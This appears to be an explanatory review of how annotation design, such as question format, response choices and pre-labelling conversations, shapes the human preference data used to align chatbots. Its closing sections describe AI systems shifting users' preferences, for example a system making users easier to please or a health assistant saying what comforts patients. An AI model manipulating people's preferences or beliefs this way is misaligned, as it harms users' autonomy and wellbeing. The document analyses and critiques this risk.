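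Before labelling, 60 annotators read about a local dispute, such as a heated meeting over housing for undocumented migrants. A chatbot guided by a hidden list of seven topics, including class, language, race and disability, then asked them about their own connection to the subject. After about five exchanges, a language model turned each conversation into a first-person account of roughly 170 words, which the annotator could reread while labelling. The other 44 annotators labelled the posts without the reading or the conversation.

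Munir and colleagues measured the spread of the ratings with entropy. If $p_k$ is the share of annotators who choose option $k$, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_{k=1}^{5}p_k\log_2 p_k.$$

Entropy is 0 bits when everyone picks the same option and 2.32 when people use all five equally. Average entropy per post was 1.88 bits without the conversation and 2.05 with it, roughly the difference between 3.7 and 4.1 equally popular options. Entropy was higher after the conversation for 20 of the 30 posts. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when everyone agrees, fell from 0.111 to 0.066. Both values are close to chance, as expected for posts chosen to divide people.

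The conversation also raised the average harm rating from 2.78 to 3.12. The share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5% to 17.3%, while "not harmful" fell from 23.2% to 17.3%.

On some individual topics, the researchers saw mainly one of the two effects. For posts about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same, so annotators moved together towards a harsher view. For posts about gender, the average hardly changed (2.94 and 2.88), but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 because people moved in opposite directions. Each category had only six to ten posts, so these differences are only suggestive.

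Part of the overall rise in entropy may be a side effect of the change in the average rating. Without the conversation, ratings leaned towards the harmless end of the scale, so a general rise would have spread them more evenly across the five options. Entropy estimates from small panels also tend to be too low, and the immigration posts had 36 raters with the conversation but only 20 without it. By a standard correction, the difference in panel size would account for about 0.02 bits of the 0.17-bit rise. Immigration was the only one of the three sets of posts on which agreement rose, from 0.082 to 0.096.

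### Did the conversation surface perspectives or suggest answers?

Munir and colleagues argue that the conversation reminded annotators of experiences they wouldn't normally use in a labelling task. The annotators' written explanations give this some support. In a sample of 240 explanations, 50.8% of those written after the conversation relied on the annotator's own experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with 20.8% of those written without it. Explanations that relied only on the literal wording of the post made up 12.5% after the conversation and 40.8% without it.

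The change was especially large among annotators whom the researchers hadn't recruited for relevant experience. These annotators mentioned one of the seven topics in 48% of explanations after the conversation, compared with 10% without it. They often mentioned a different topic from the one used in recruitment. For example, some people rating the gender posts wrote about class or where they grew up. Several annotators also used their background to justify a lower harm rating, which they would be unlikely to do if the conversation had only taught them to find posts harmful.

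But the conversation also gave annotators a strong hint about what the researchers were looking for, because the chatbot had instructions to ask how people's backgrounds shaped the way they read such content. Two of the twelve sampled annotators who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. Five of the twelve written accounts contained something that the conversation didn't support, so some annotators may have been responding to an AI system's version of their lives. Munir and colleagues accept that annotators may have given higher harm ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them.

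They treat the rise in entropy as their main evidence against this explanation, because pressure towards one answer should make people agree more. But that holds only if everyone gives in to the pressure. Suppose ten annotators would all rate a post 2, and a suggestion moves five of them to 4. Entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, although nobody has drawn on a new perspective. Drawing on real experience can also lower entropy, for instance if the conversation helps everyone recognise the same coded insult.

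We therefore can't tell from higher entropy whether the conversation brought out views people already held or suggested answers to them. Each annotator rated each post only once, so the higher entropy could also mean that people wavered more.

In a better test, another group would have an equally long conversation about something unrelated. Researchers could also record people's experiences beforehand and predict which way each person's ratings would move. If the predictions were accurate, the conversation was probably drawing on something the annotators already had. Repeating the ratings weeks later would be less decisive, because Munir and colleagues think of a perspective as a state that an interface can activate. On that view, a real perspective might fade along with the memory of the conversation.

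Even if the researchers are right, a developer still has to choose between the two distributions. Annotators recruited for relevant experience rated the posts about as harmful on average as the others did, so recruiting a diverse panel may not be enough to reveal its diversity. The researchers also warn that someone could use a similar method to manufacture the distribution of judgments they want.

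### One screen or two

Much smaller changes can also move the average. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 annotators to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, but the researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task. Three people labelled each tweet in each version.

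| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

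Annotators used each label least often when both appeared on one screen. Kern and colleagues think this version is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. When annotators went through all the tweets twice, they used each label less often if it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest people may have been tired by then.

For a tweet with the average share of hate-speech labels, two random annotators would disagree 39% of the time in the one-screen version and 45% in the version with the highest share. This difference could arise even if annotators' values were the same in both versions.

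The size of these effects varies between studies. Kern and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In their own experiment, the corresponding figures for the two-screen versions were 29.6% and 28.2%, a much smaller gap.

They also trained a separate model on the labels from each version, using BERT, an early language model. The model trained on one-screen labels was the least accurate at predicting offensive language across all five versions, at 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. But models did no better when the researchers tested them on labels from the version they were trained on. By contrast, in Bansal and colleagues' study, reward models scored better when the evaluation used the same format as their training.

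Accuracy may understate how much question design affects a pluralistic model. A classifier can sort most tweets correctly even if annotators use a label slightly more often in one version of the question than in another, but a model that has to match the share of annotators who use the label has a different target in each version.

*Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, a follow-up by Beck, Eckman and colleagues, found that people's judgments also change with the order in which they see items. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* noticed this while scoring how subjective texts were. After several highly subjective texts, the annotator tended to score the next ones lower than they might have otherwise.

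Each annotator on that project saw the texts in a different random order, a common precaution against the same neighbouring texts always raising or lowering a text's score. But this means two people with identical standards may score a text differently because they have just read different things. They would agree more if everyone saw the texts in the same order, but each text's average score would partly reflect what came before it.

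### When people can't choose to treat everyone equally

A question can also create disagreement by leaving out the answer most people want. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that can't avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, players chose between two outcomes, such as killing three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers.

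The researchers then estimated how much each of nine factors affected these choices. Age had one of the largest effects, with players 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over less fit people, and people of higher social status over those of lower status. They had no way to say that a car should ignore these characteristics.

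In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added that option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain simpler questions about how carmakers should program the cars. One group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

When people had to favour one sex, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. A pluralistic model fitted to the forced choices would give about 12% of its weight to saving men over women, although at most 2.1% of the group offered equal treatment chose to favour either sex. Adding that option lowers the entropy of the answers from 0.54 bits to at most 0.17, even though people have more answers to choose from.

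In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected that the new option was attractively worded because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. They pointed out that it would have been just as accurate to offer a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In their second study, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Awad and colleagues calculated that support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower in this study than in the first on half of the questions. The second study used a different online panel with only American participants, so the wording may not explain the whole drop. Support for ignoring gender was still 92.6%.

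The extra option didn't produce consensus on everything. With the new wording, 53.1% wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it, and nearly half did not.

After making their choices, Moral Machine players could also set sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. In Awad and colleagues' slider data from 585,531 players, the midpoint was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status. But most players still favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally.

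Each slider also started at a position estimated from the player's earlier choices. That starting position could have anchored the player's answer, although more than 99% of players moved at least one slider.

Awad and colleagues allow for two explanations of the conflicting results. The methods may measure different aspects of one stable set of preferences, or people's preferences may be fragmented and not yet settled. Either way, a developer who asks about age could find a strong preference for saving the young or a large majority for ignoring age, depending on the method.

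Comparisons of chatbot responses can force the same kind of choice. Suppose both responses to a question about abortion take a side, and most annotators would prefer a balanced answer. They still have to pick one, so the data will show a split over abortion instead of a shared preference for balance. A tie button, which earlier helped identify people with no preference, wouldn't solve this, because these annotators prefer a response that isn't offered.

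### What "helpful" means to different annotators

Annotators can also seem to disagree about values because the task doesn't make clear what they should judge. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two of the datasets that Halpern and colleagues used to train their ensembles. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences. These figures aren't directly comparable, because only MultiPref asked annotators for a direct choice.

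Three of the researchers then read a sample of 50 disagreements from each dataset and sorted them by likely cause. A disagreement could have more than one cause. The table leaves out two less common causes.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
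| Taste, for instance in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not annotators' errors. That would be a good reason to preserve the disagreements, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and responses. They also agreed only moderately with one another about those causes. Without repeated judgments, they couldn't tell whether a preference for short answers was lasting or temporary.

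Some apparent differences in taste may be different guesses about the user. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words and the other is 53. An annotator who pictures a shopper in a hurry may choose the short one, while another who pictures someone unsure what to buy may choose the long one. Both annotators could still agree on how a chatbot should treat each kind of user. A developer could test this by describing the user in the prompt and checking whether the disagreement shrinks.

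The criterion can be just as unclear. HelpSteer2 annotators gave each response a single score for overall helpfulness. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Buyl and colleagues showing that annotators have a lot of discretion in applying principles such as "helpful" and "harmless", and often apply them differently. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that such differences can be mistaken for differences in values.

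More precise questions can make disagreement disappear. Suppose 100 annotators all think response A is more informative and response B is more comforting, but they split 60/40 over which is more "helpful" because they read the word differently. All 100 would agree if the developer instead asked which response is more informative, or which is more comforting.

But narrower questions can hide real differences in values. People who agree on which response is more informative and which is more comforting may still disagree about which quality matters more to someone who has just lost a job. Two separate questions about these qualities would miss that disagreement, so the developer also needs a question that describes the situation and asks which response the chatbot should give.

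People seem able to judge several qualities separately. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses on five qualities. Of the responses that people rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic. If they had been asked for a single score, they would have had to combine the two judgments, and the data wouldn't show how.

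The number of options on the scale also affects how much disagreement a dataset contains. If one person answers "agree" and another "strongly agree", they count as disagreeing on a five-point scale but not on a three-point one. Ali and colleagues found disagreement in 85.3% of cases, but they counted any difference on a five-point scale. Three people answering at random on that scale would differ 96% of the time.

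Ali and colleagues also trained models on five-point, three-point and two-point versions of the data. Training on the five-point version reduced toxic output by about 22% more than training on the two-point version. But they made the shorter scales by merging or dropping people's five-point answers, so the result shows the effect of simplifying the data after collection, not how people would have answered with fewer options.

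### The responses on offer

Annotators can express a preference only about something that differs between the responses they see. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to find recurring differences between paired responses in seven datasets, then checked which ones predicted people's choices.

PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values, but showed them different kinds of responses. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the chatbot engaged with the subject. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with deliberately diverse values, so they differed more in content, such as whether they discussed the environment or social justice.

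A developer who used only PRISM might conclude that people disagree mostly about how neutral or forthcoming a chatbot should be. In Community Alignment, the same people would have had more chances to disagree about what a chatbot should recommend. This difference can arise even if the design doesn't change how people answer, because the responses people are shown determine which disagreements the data can contain.

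Movva and colleagues also found that some preferences reverse between datasets. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, while in Anthropic's dataset, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Jokes helped on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt in Anthropic's data. These datasets differ in their users, prompts and instructions, so we can't tell from the reversals how much the design alone matters. But a developer who combined the datasets could mistake differences between websites for differences between people.

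A preference in the data may not reflect the value it seems to reflect. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the user's request. A reward model could still learn to avoid sustainability when it is relevant.

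Individual Community Alignment annotators differed most clearly on format. Most preferred bulleted lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adapting predictions to each annotator's format preference made the predictions slightly better. This fits Eldagla and colleagues' finding that accounting for personal preferences barely improved predictions on the same dataset.

### Teaching annotators how to answer

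Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to use the influence of the question, which most of the researchers discussed so far treat as a problem. Reward models assume that people choose between options by a particular rule, and this assumption is often wrong. They tried to get people to answer in the way the model assumes, rather than changing the model to fit people.

Researchers taught participants a simple delivery game in which a vehicle earns or loses points, then asked them to compare short stretches of play. Participants could do this by adding up the points earned in each stretch, or by judging how close the driver's decisions came to the best possible ones. A path that collects a coin but heads away from the goal might do well under the first rule and badly under the second. Because everyone learned the same points system, the researchers could study changes in people's answers while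 keeping the underlying goal the same.

Showing participants the figures relevant to either rule, or training them to calculate those figures, moved their answers towards that rule. In a different game, only participants trained to add up points still followed their rule significantly more than untrained participants did. The other rule takes more effort to apply, and participants who had learned it found it harder to stay focused.

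Changing only the question had a weaker effect. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes made people follow the points rule slightly more. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect, perhaps because people already tended to judge decisions. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly increased people's use of the decision rule instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, so these results are tentative, but they suggest that developers can't easily predict the effect of a new wording.

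Conformity was useful in this game because the game had a known points system to recover. Most of the interventions led to reward functions that produced good play more often. With chatbots, people may disagree about the rule. If a developer trains every annotator to judge only accuracy, the annotators will probably agree more, but the data will no longer show that some of them cared more about kindness. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured only whether their participants followed the intended rule, not whether they became more alike.

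A developer could deliberately ask different questions and keep the answers separate. People may say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and also that buying a ticket is a bad decision. These answers don't conflict, and the developer learns more from both than from either alone.

People's choices can also depend on what they think the AI system can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well and others a video of it drifting between lanes and crashing. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving.

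The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included 46 people in each group and only the answers they were extremely confident about. Still, the result suggests another source of apparent value conflict. Two annotators who care equally about safety may choose differently because one trusts the car more.

### Design choices and their effects

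The table shows each design's effect on the average answer separately from its effect on the spread of answers. Most of the experiments measured the effect on the average more directly than the effect on the spread.

| Design choice | Effect on the average answer | Effect on apparent diversity | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation about lived experience before labelling | Higher harm ratings overall | Wider overall, but not on every topic | Moderate for a change, weak for its cause: one experiment with 104 people |
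| Both labels on one screen | Fewer tweets labelled as hateful or offensive | Changes with the share of labels | Strong for the average: 917 randomly assigned people |
| Different random order of items for each annotator | Spreads order effects across items | Probably wider | Moderate for order effects, weak for the spread |
| Adding an option to treat people equally | Large move away from favouring one group | Much narrower for gender, but not for obeying the law | Strong for an effect, though its size depends on wording |
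| Clearer criteria and descriptions of the user | Depends on the criterion | Probably narrower | Indirect: researchers inferred the causes of disagreement |
| More points on the rating scale | Not established | More recorded disagreement | Follows from counting any difference as disagreement |
| Responses written to express different values | Not established | More kinds of disagreement can appear | Moderate: a comparison of existing datasets |
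| Training annotators to follow one rule | Towards the rule, though not always in a new task | Probably narrower, but not measured | Moderate for the average: random assignment, but ten people per group |
| Rewording the question to suggest a rule | Small and sometimes unintended | Not measured | Weak: nine or ten people per group |
| Showing an AI system performing badly instead of well | Towards caution | Not measured | Weak: a small effect among 92 people |

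## Which answers should an AI system be aligned to?

In the medical example, the accurate answer has 70% support when annotators compare the two answers side by side and 40% when they rate each alone. Both figures correctly describe what people did. A developer training a chatbot needs a reason to use one of these figures, or some other, and more judgments in the same two formats won't provide it. The reason has to come partly from what the developer wants annotators for.

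### What annotators are there to do

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. Or they may have authority because of whom they represent, meaning that their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

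Coyne finds all three in published work. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when hiring annotators. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which treats the annotators' answers as evidence. In "jury learning", a developer decides which groups' predicted votes settle a question and in what proportions, which gives those groups a kind of authority.

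Unstable answers cause a different problem in each role. If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgment, the thirty who switch between the two medical answers are sometimes failing to do so. The designers can read both answers and correct the annotators, and there is no disagreement worth preserving. The designers should also check their own judgment in both formats, because framing can affect experts too.

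If annotators' answers are evidence about a fact, the better format is the one in which they are right more often, which the developer can identify by testing them on cases with known answers. Large panels help only if the format doesn't mislead most people. When each of 101 annotators independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the format lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

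A developer who wants to know what a community thinks needs to estimate how its members' answers are split. Coyne recommends keeping this split as a percentage and not using agreement between annotators as a test of quality. Unstable answers are most damaging for this purpose, because there may be no single percentage to estimate.

Authority depends less on stability, since a referendum can settle the question on the ballot even if another wording would have produced another result. But whoever chooses the wording holds some of the power. A developer who tried two question formats and kept the one with the more convenient result would be making the decision while appearing to leave it to the public. Coyne warns that developers can seem to pass responsibility to annotators while retaining most of the control. One safeguard would be to have someone independent choose the format before anyone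 votes.

Annotators can also disagree because their role is unclear. An annotator told to check that responses are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" might apply company policy, her own standards or her community's. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators often agree so little.

Coyne proposes collecting judgments of different qualities separately and giving annotators a suitable role for each. Annotators would provide evidence about medication doses and about what their community finds offensive, extend the designers' judgment on tone, and have authority over whether a chatbot should take sides in political controversies. Coyne acknowledges that somebody still has to weigh the qualities against each other. That is the difficult part of the medical example, because annotators disagree about how much detail to give up for accuracy.

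### Treating variation as weak preference

A defender of the annotator fraction can accept that people's answers vary and still call them preferences. Random utility models, which economists use to study choice, divide the value a person places on a response into a fixed part and a part that changes from one occasion to the next:

$$U_A=v_A+\varepsilon_A,\qquad U_B=v_B+\varepsilon_B.$$

The person picks whichever response has the higher total. Under a common assumption about the changing parts, this gives the Bradley-Terry formula. By that formula, if someone picks A 75% of the time, $v_A$ exceeds $v_B$ by ln(75/25), or about 1.10, which is a moderate preference for A.

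This approach uses everybody's answers and doesn't require the developer to decide which of a person's conflicting answers is the real one. It also seems fair to people who face a close trade-off. If an annotator sees good reasons for both responses and switches between them, giving some weight to each represents her better than counting only one.

But this reading doesn't fit people who have no preference, as Ghafouri and colleagues object. Defenders can reply that a richer statistical model could include separate noise terms for each annotator and item. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that extra noise terms don't show which answers to discard and which to preserve.

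Even a model that matches the split in each format leaves the developer to choose between 70% and 40%. Averaging over formats doesn't avoid the choice, because the average depends on how often the developer uses each one. If a share $q$ of the judgments are side by side, the accurate answer's overall support is

$$0.40+0.30q.$$

Support is 67% if nine-tenths of the judgments are side by side, and 43% if one-tenth are, although the annotators are the same.

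The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, raise a problem for any rule that follows whatever a person chooses most often. Counting situations means little, because an experimenter can keep adding variations of one situation. They add that people may choose best in an unusual situation, for example if they tend to misunderstand their options unless someone presents them in a particular way.

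Mixing formats can also exaggerate disagreement. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that dividing voters evenly between two wordings of a referendum pulls the overall result towards 50%. Suppose half of a group of annotators are steady and favour A by 90 to 10, while the other half choose whichever response the format favours. An even mix of formats gives A

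$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.70.$$

The data show a 30% minority for B, but only 5% of the annotators consistently prefer it.

### Counting only choices that hold across framings

Bernheim and Rangel propose relying on a person's choices only where they don't conflict. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but shouldn't affect how an outsider evaluates the options. Examples are the order of the options, the default and an arbitrary anchor. If $C(X,d)$ is what a person would choose from the set of options $X$ under condition $d$, then $x$ is unambiguously chosen over $y$ when

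$$x\,P^{*}\,y \iff y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x,y\in X.$$

In words, the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the conditions.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation has no cycles, provided it takes account of choices from every finite set of options. They also prove that it ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling any choice. Their approach suits constructed preferences because they respect choices for their own sake, without assuming that people have hidden preferences that those choices reveal.

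In the medical example, 40 of the 100 annotators unambiguously choose the accurate answer, 30 unambiguously choose the detailed one, and the other 30 have no unambiguous ranking. Support for the accurate answer therefore ranges from 40%, if none of those other 30 count towards it, to 70%, if they all do. A developer could train a reward model by penalising only predictions outside that range.

To find the range this way, the developer has to question each person in both formats. Goldin and Reck show how to find it with one answer from each person under three assumptions: the developer assigns people to formats at random, people who would choose the same answer in both formats prefer that answer, and the format pushes everyone it affects in the same direction.

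Comparing answers side by side pushes people towards the accurate one, so the 30% who still choose detail must be consistent. Separate ratings push people towards detail, so the 40% who still favour accuracy must also be consistent. That makes 70% of annotators consistent, and the share of them who prefer the accurate answer is

$$\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.30}\approx0.57.$$

If the format can push people in both directions, we can infer much less from the data. Suppose ten people always prefer accuracy, sixty prefer it only side by side, thirty prefer it only in separate ratings, and nobody always prefers detail. The shares preferring accuracy are again 70% side by side and 40% in separate ratings, but support for accuracy could now be anywhere from 10% to 100%. This is plausible, since Lemli and Landy found switches in both directions in their study of medical programmes.

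The 57% can serve as an estimate for everyone only if people who are easily swayed have the same preferences, on average, as people who aren't. Goldin and Reck examined this with data on workplace pensions, where some employees had to opt in and others had to opt out. Employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol, so the consistent employees weren't representative of the rest. Removing inconsistent annotators could distort a dataset in the same way.

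A developer who relies only on consistent choices has no guidance about people whose choices conflict, and the range can widen with every new format. If a third format led twenty of the forty consistent supporters of accuracy to choose detail, the lower limit would fall from 40% to 20%. With enough formats, the range might run from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the set of answers by dropping choices people made after misreading their options. They imagine someone who picks one option when he hears both described and the other when he has to read part of the description. If the room was dark, he may have misread the text, so the second choice deserves less weight. A developer could likewise discard a vote for the detailed medical answer if the annotator had overlooked a wrong dose in it. If she noticed the mistake and still preferred the detailed answer, this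 rule gives no reason to discard her vote.

Asking the annotators which format should count would be more democratic, but their answer would be another choice made under particular conditions. The developer would need a reason to trust it over the choices it was meant to decide between. Asking the annotators whether to trust that answer would raise the same problem, and Bernheim and Rangel see no natural place to stop.

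Consistent answers can also mislead because, as Goldin and Reck note, people who have the same bias in every format will look as if they are revealing a preference. If annotators trust a confident tone both when they compare answers side by side and when they rate them separately, this method will count the tone as something they want.

### Asking in the format people use

Another way to choose is to collect judgments in the format in which users will read the chatbot's replies. Annotators often compare two responses, but a user normally sees one. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that people comparing options overestimate how much the differences will matter to them later. Someone comparing a tedious job at $70,000 with an interesting one at $60,000 sees the extra $10,000 clearly. Once she has the tedious job, she is bored every day but rarely thinks about the lower salary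 she turned down.

They asked 249 students to imagine that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. One group considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, from 1 to 9. Four other groups each considered one figure. The table shows the average ratings for the three scenarios in which the book sold.

| Copies sold | Happiness when comparing scenarios | Happiness when considering one scenario |
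|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the scenarios predicted that selling 240 copies instead of 80 would add 5.2 points of happiness. When separate groups each considered only one of these figures, their predictions differed by 0.72 points, which was not statistically significant.

According to Hsee and Zhang, comparison exaggerates differences of degree, such as 80 sales versus 240, but usually not differences of kind, such as some sales versus none. For a chatbot, listing nine side effects instead of eight would be a difference of degree, while recommending a safe dose instead of a dangerous one would be a difference of kind. A reward model trained on comparisons might therefore put too much weight on small improvements that users would never notice.

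The evidence is better for imagined feelings than for real ones. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 people. The result for the poems replicated, but in the other experiment, about the experience of copying and pasting positive or negative words, people making comparisons did not consistently overestimate the differences.

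In the medical example, matching the format of use would favour the 40% figure, and so the detailed answer. But a user who sees only that answer may not notice its mistake, whereas an annotator who compares it with the accurate answer is more likely to notice it. Hsee and Zhang judge choices by how happy people are with the result. That is a reasonable test for a bedtime story but a poor one for medical advice, because a patient can be pleased with advice that harms her. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly warn about health assistants that learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment.

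Showing annotators one response at a time also reproduces only part of a user's situation. An annotator rating medical advice isn't ill, won't take the medicine and won't find out whether the advice was good. Asking real users a month later might come closer, at least when they can judge the results of the advice.

A developer could use side-by-side comparisons to help find errors and omissions, and separate ratings to learn whether the remaining differences matter to someone reading a single answer. The developer would then have to decide which differences count as errors, and that is easier for a wrong drug dose than for a missing political argument.

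### Helping people reach considered views

A developer could help annotators think before they answer, instead of choosing between their quick answers. Annotators would get relevant facts, hear opposing arguments and have time to discuss them. Some conflicts might then disappear. Kahneman observed this with the theatre problem, but not with the disease problem.

Political scientists have tested this kind of deliberation on a large scale. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) studied more than 500 American voters who spent a long weekend discussing five national issues in moderated groups. They had balanced briefing materials and could question experts. A control group answered the same survey questions but did not attend.

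The participants' views on policy changed a lot, and Democrats and Republicans generally moved closer together. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80% to about 40%. A pluralistic model fitted to the participants' answers before the weekend would have had a very different target from one fitted to their answers afterwards.

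The control group makes it unlikely that news events or repeated questions caused the change. But it doesn't show whether people changed their answers because of the facts, the arguments, the moderators or a wish to get along with the strangers at their table. Someone also chose the briefing materials and experts, and a different programme might have led people to different answers. The conversation that Munir and colleagues held with annotators before labelling raises the same doubt on a smaller scale.

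Bernheim and Rangel's objection to asking people which format should count therefore also applies to deliberation, because an answer given after a weekend of discussion is still given under particular conditions. But researchers can test whether those conditions deserve trust. Organisers with opposing politics could each design a programme for similar groups of people. If the groups reached similar views, it would be harder to attribute the result to one organiser's choices. Researchers could also ask participants months later whether they still held their new views.

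Nobody can hold a weekend of discussion for each of the hundreds of thousands of comparisons in a training set, but a group can deliberate about general principles. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside group, chosen for instance because it is representative, selects written principles and an AI system applies them to individual responses. The group answers far fewer questions, so it can consider each more carefully. But principles such as "avoid harm" leave a lot for the AI system to interpret.

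### When the AI system changes what people want

People's preferences also change while they use a chatbot. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should therefore stop treating preferences as a fixed target and consider how an AI system affects them over time. Their model follows the state of the world $x_t$, a person's preferences $\theta_t$ and a person's beliefs $b_t$. Each step depends on what the system does, $a_t$, and on how it presents information and asks questions, $m_t$:

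$$(x_{t+1},\theta_{t+1},b_{t+1})\sim P(\cdot\mid x_t,\theta_t,b_t,a_t,m_t).$$

$m_t$ includes elicitation, so in this model a question can change the preference it is meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran treat such changes as something an AI system will inevitably cause and a developer has to manage, whereas the other approaches treat them as a problem with the data.

The argument is strongest for systems that people use every day. If a recommender system shows someone short, exciting videos for a year, she may come to prefer them. The system would then look well aligned if it satisfied her new preference perfectly, even though it helped create it.

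The danger is that a developer could use the same model to justify manipulation. It can be easier to change what people want than to give them what they want, and a system that is free to influence $\theta_t$ could make its users easier to please. Kanwal and Tran propose five limits to prevent this:

- The system shouldn't create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants and long-term values.
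- The person should endorse the outcome when looking back.
- The system should change preferences only so much, and only so fast.
- It shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what someone wants, it should keep their options open.

Each limit has weaknesses. Someone who has been manipulated may sincerely endorse the result, so later approval can't show that the influence was acceptable. A limit on speed alone would allow large changes in small steps. If a chatbot lowered the weight a person gives to accuracy by 0.01 a week, the weight could fall from 0.90 to 0.38 in a year. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on the total change.

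Their formula for that limit compares a person's average expected preferences with and without the system's influence. As written, it could allow a system with an even chance of pushing someone strongly towards either of two opposite views, because the average could stay the same.

The limit also requires a baseline. A tutor is supposed to change how students think, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one rather than with no tutor. They also acknowledge that protecting people's existing preferences isn't always right, for example when those preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Someone then has to decide which changes count as improvements. Kanwal and Tran make that decision explicit but don't say who should make it or how large each limit should be.

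A stricter rule would avoid that decision by requiring every version of a person to agree. Kanwal and Tran describe a proposal by Carroll and colleagues that accepts an AI system's behaviour only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and in practice it might often be the only option that does. Bernheim and Rangel's rule has a similar weakness. Requiring more versions of a person to agree makes a rule safer but gives developers less guidance about what to do.

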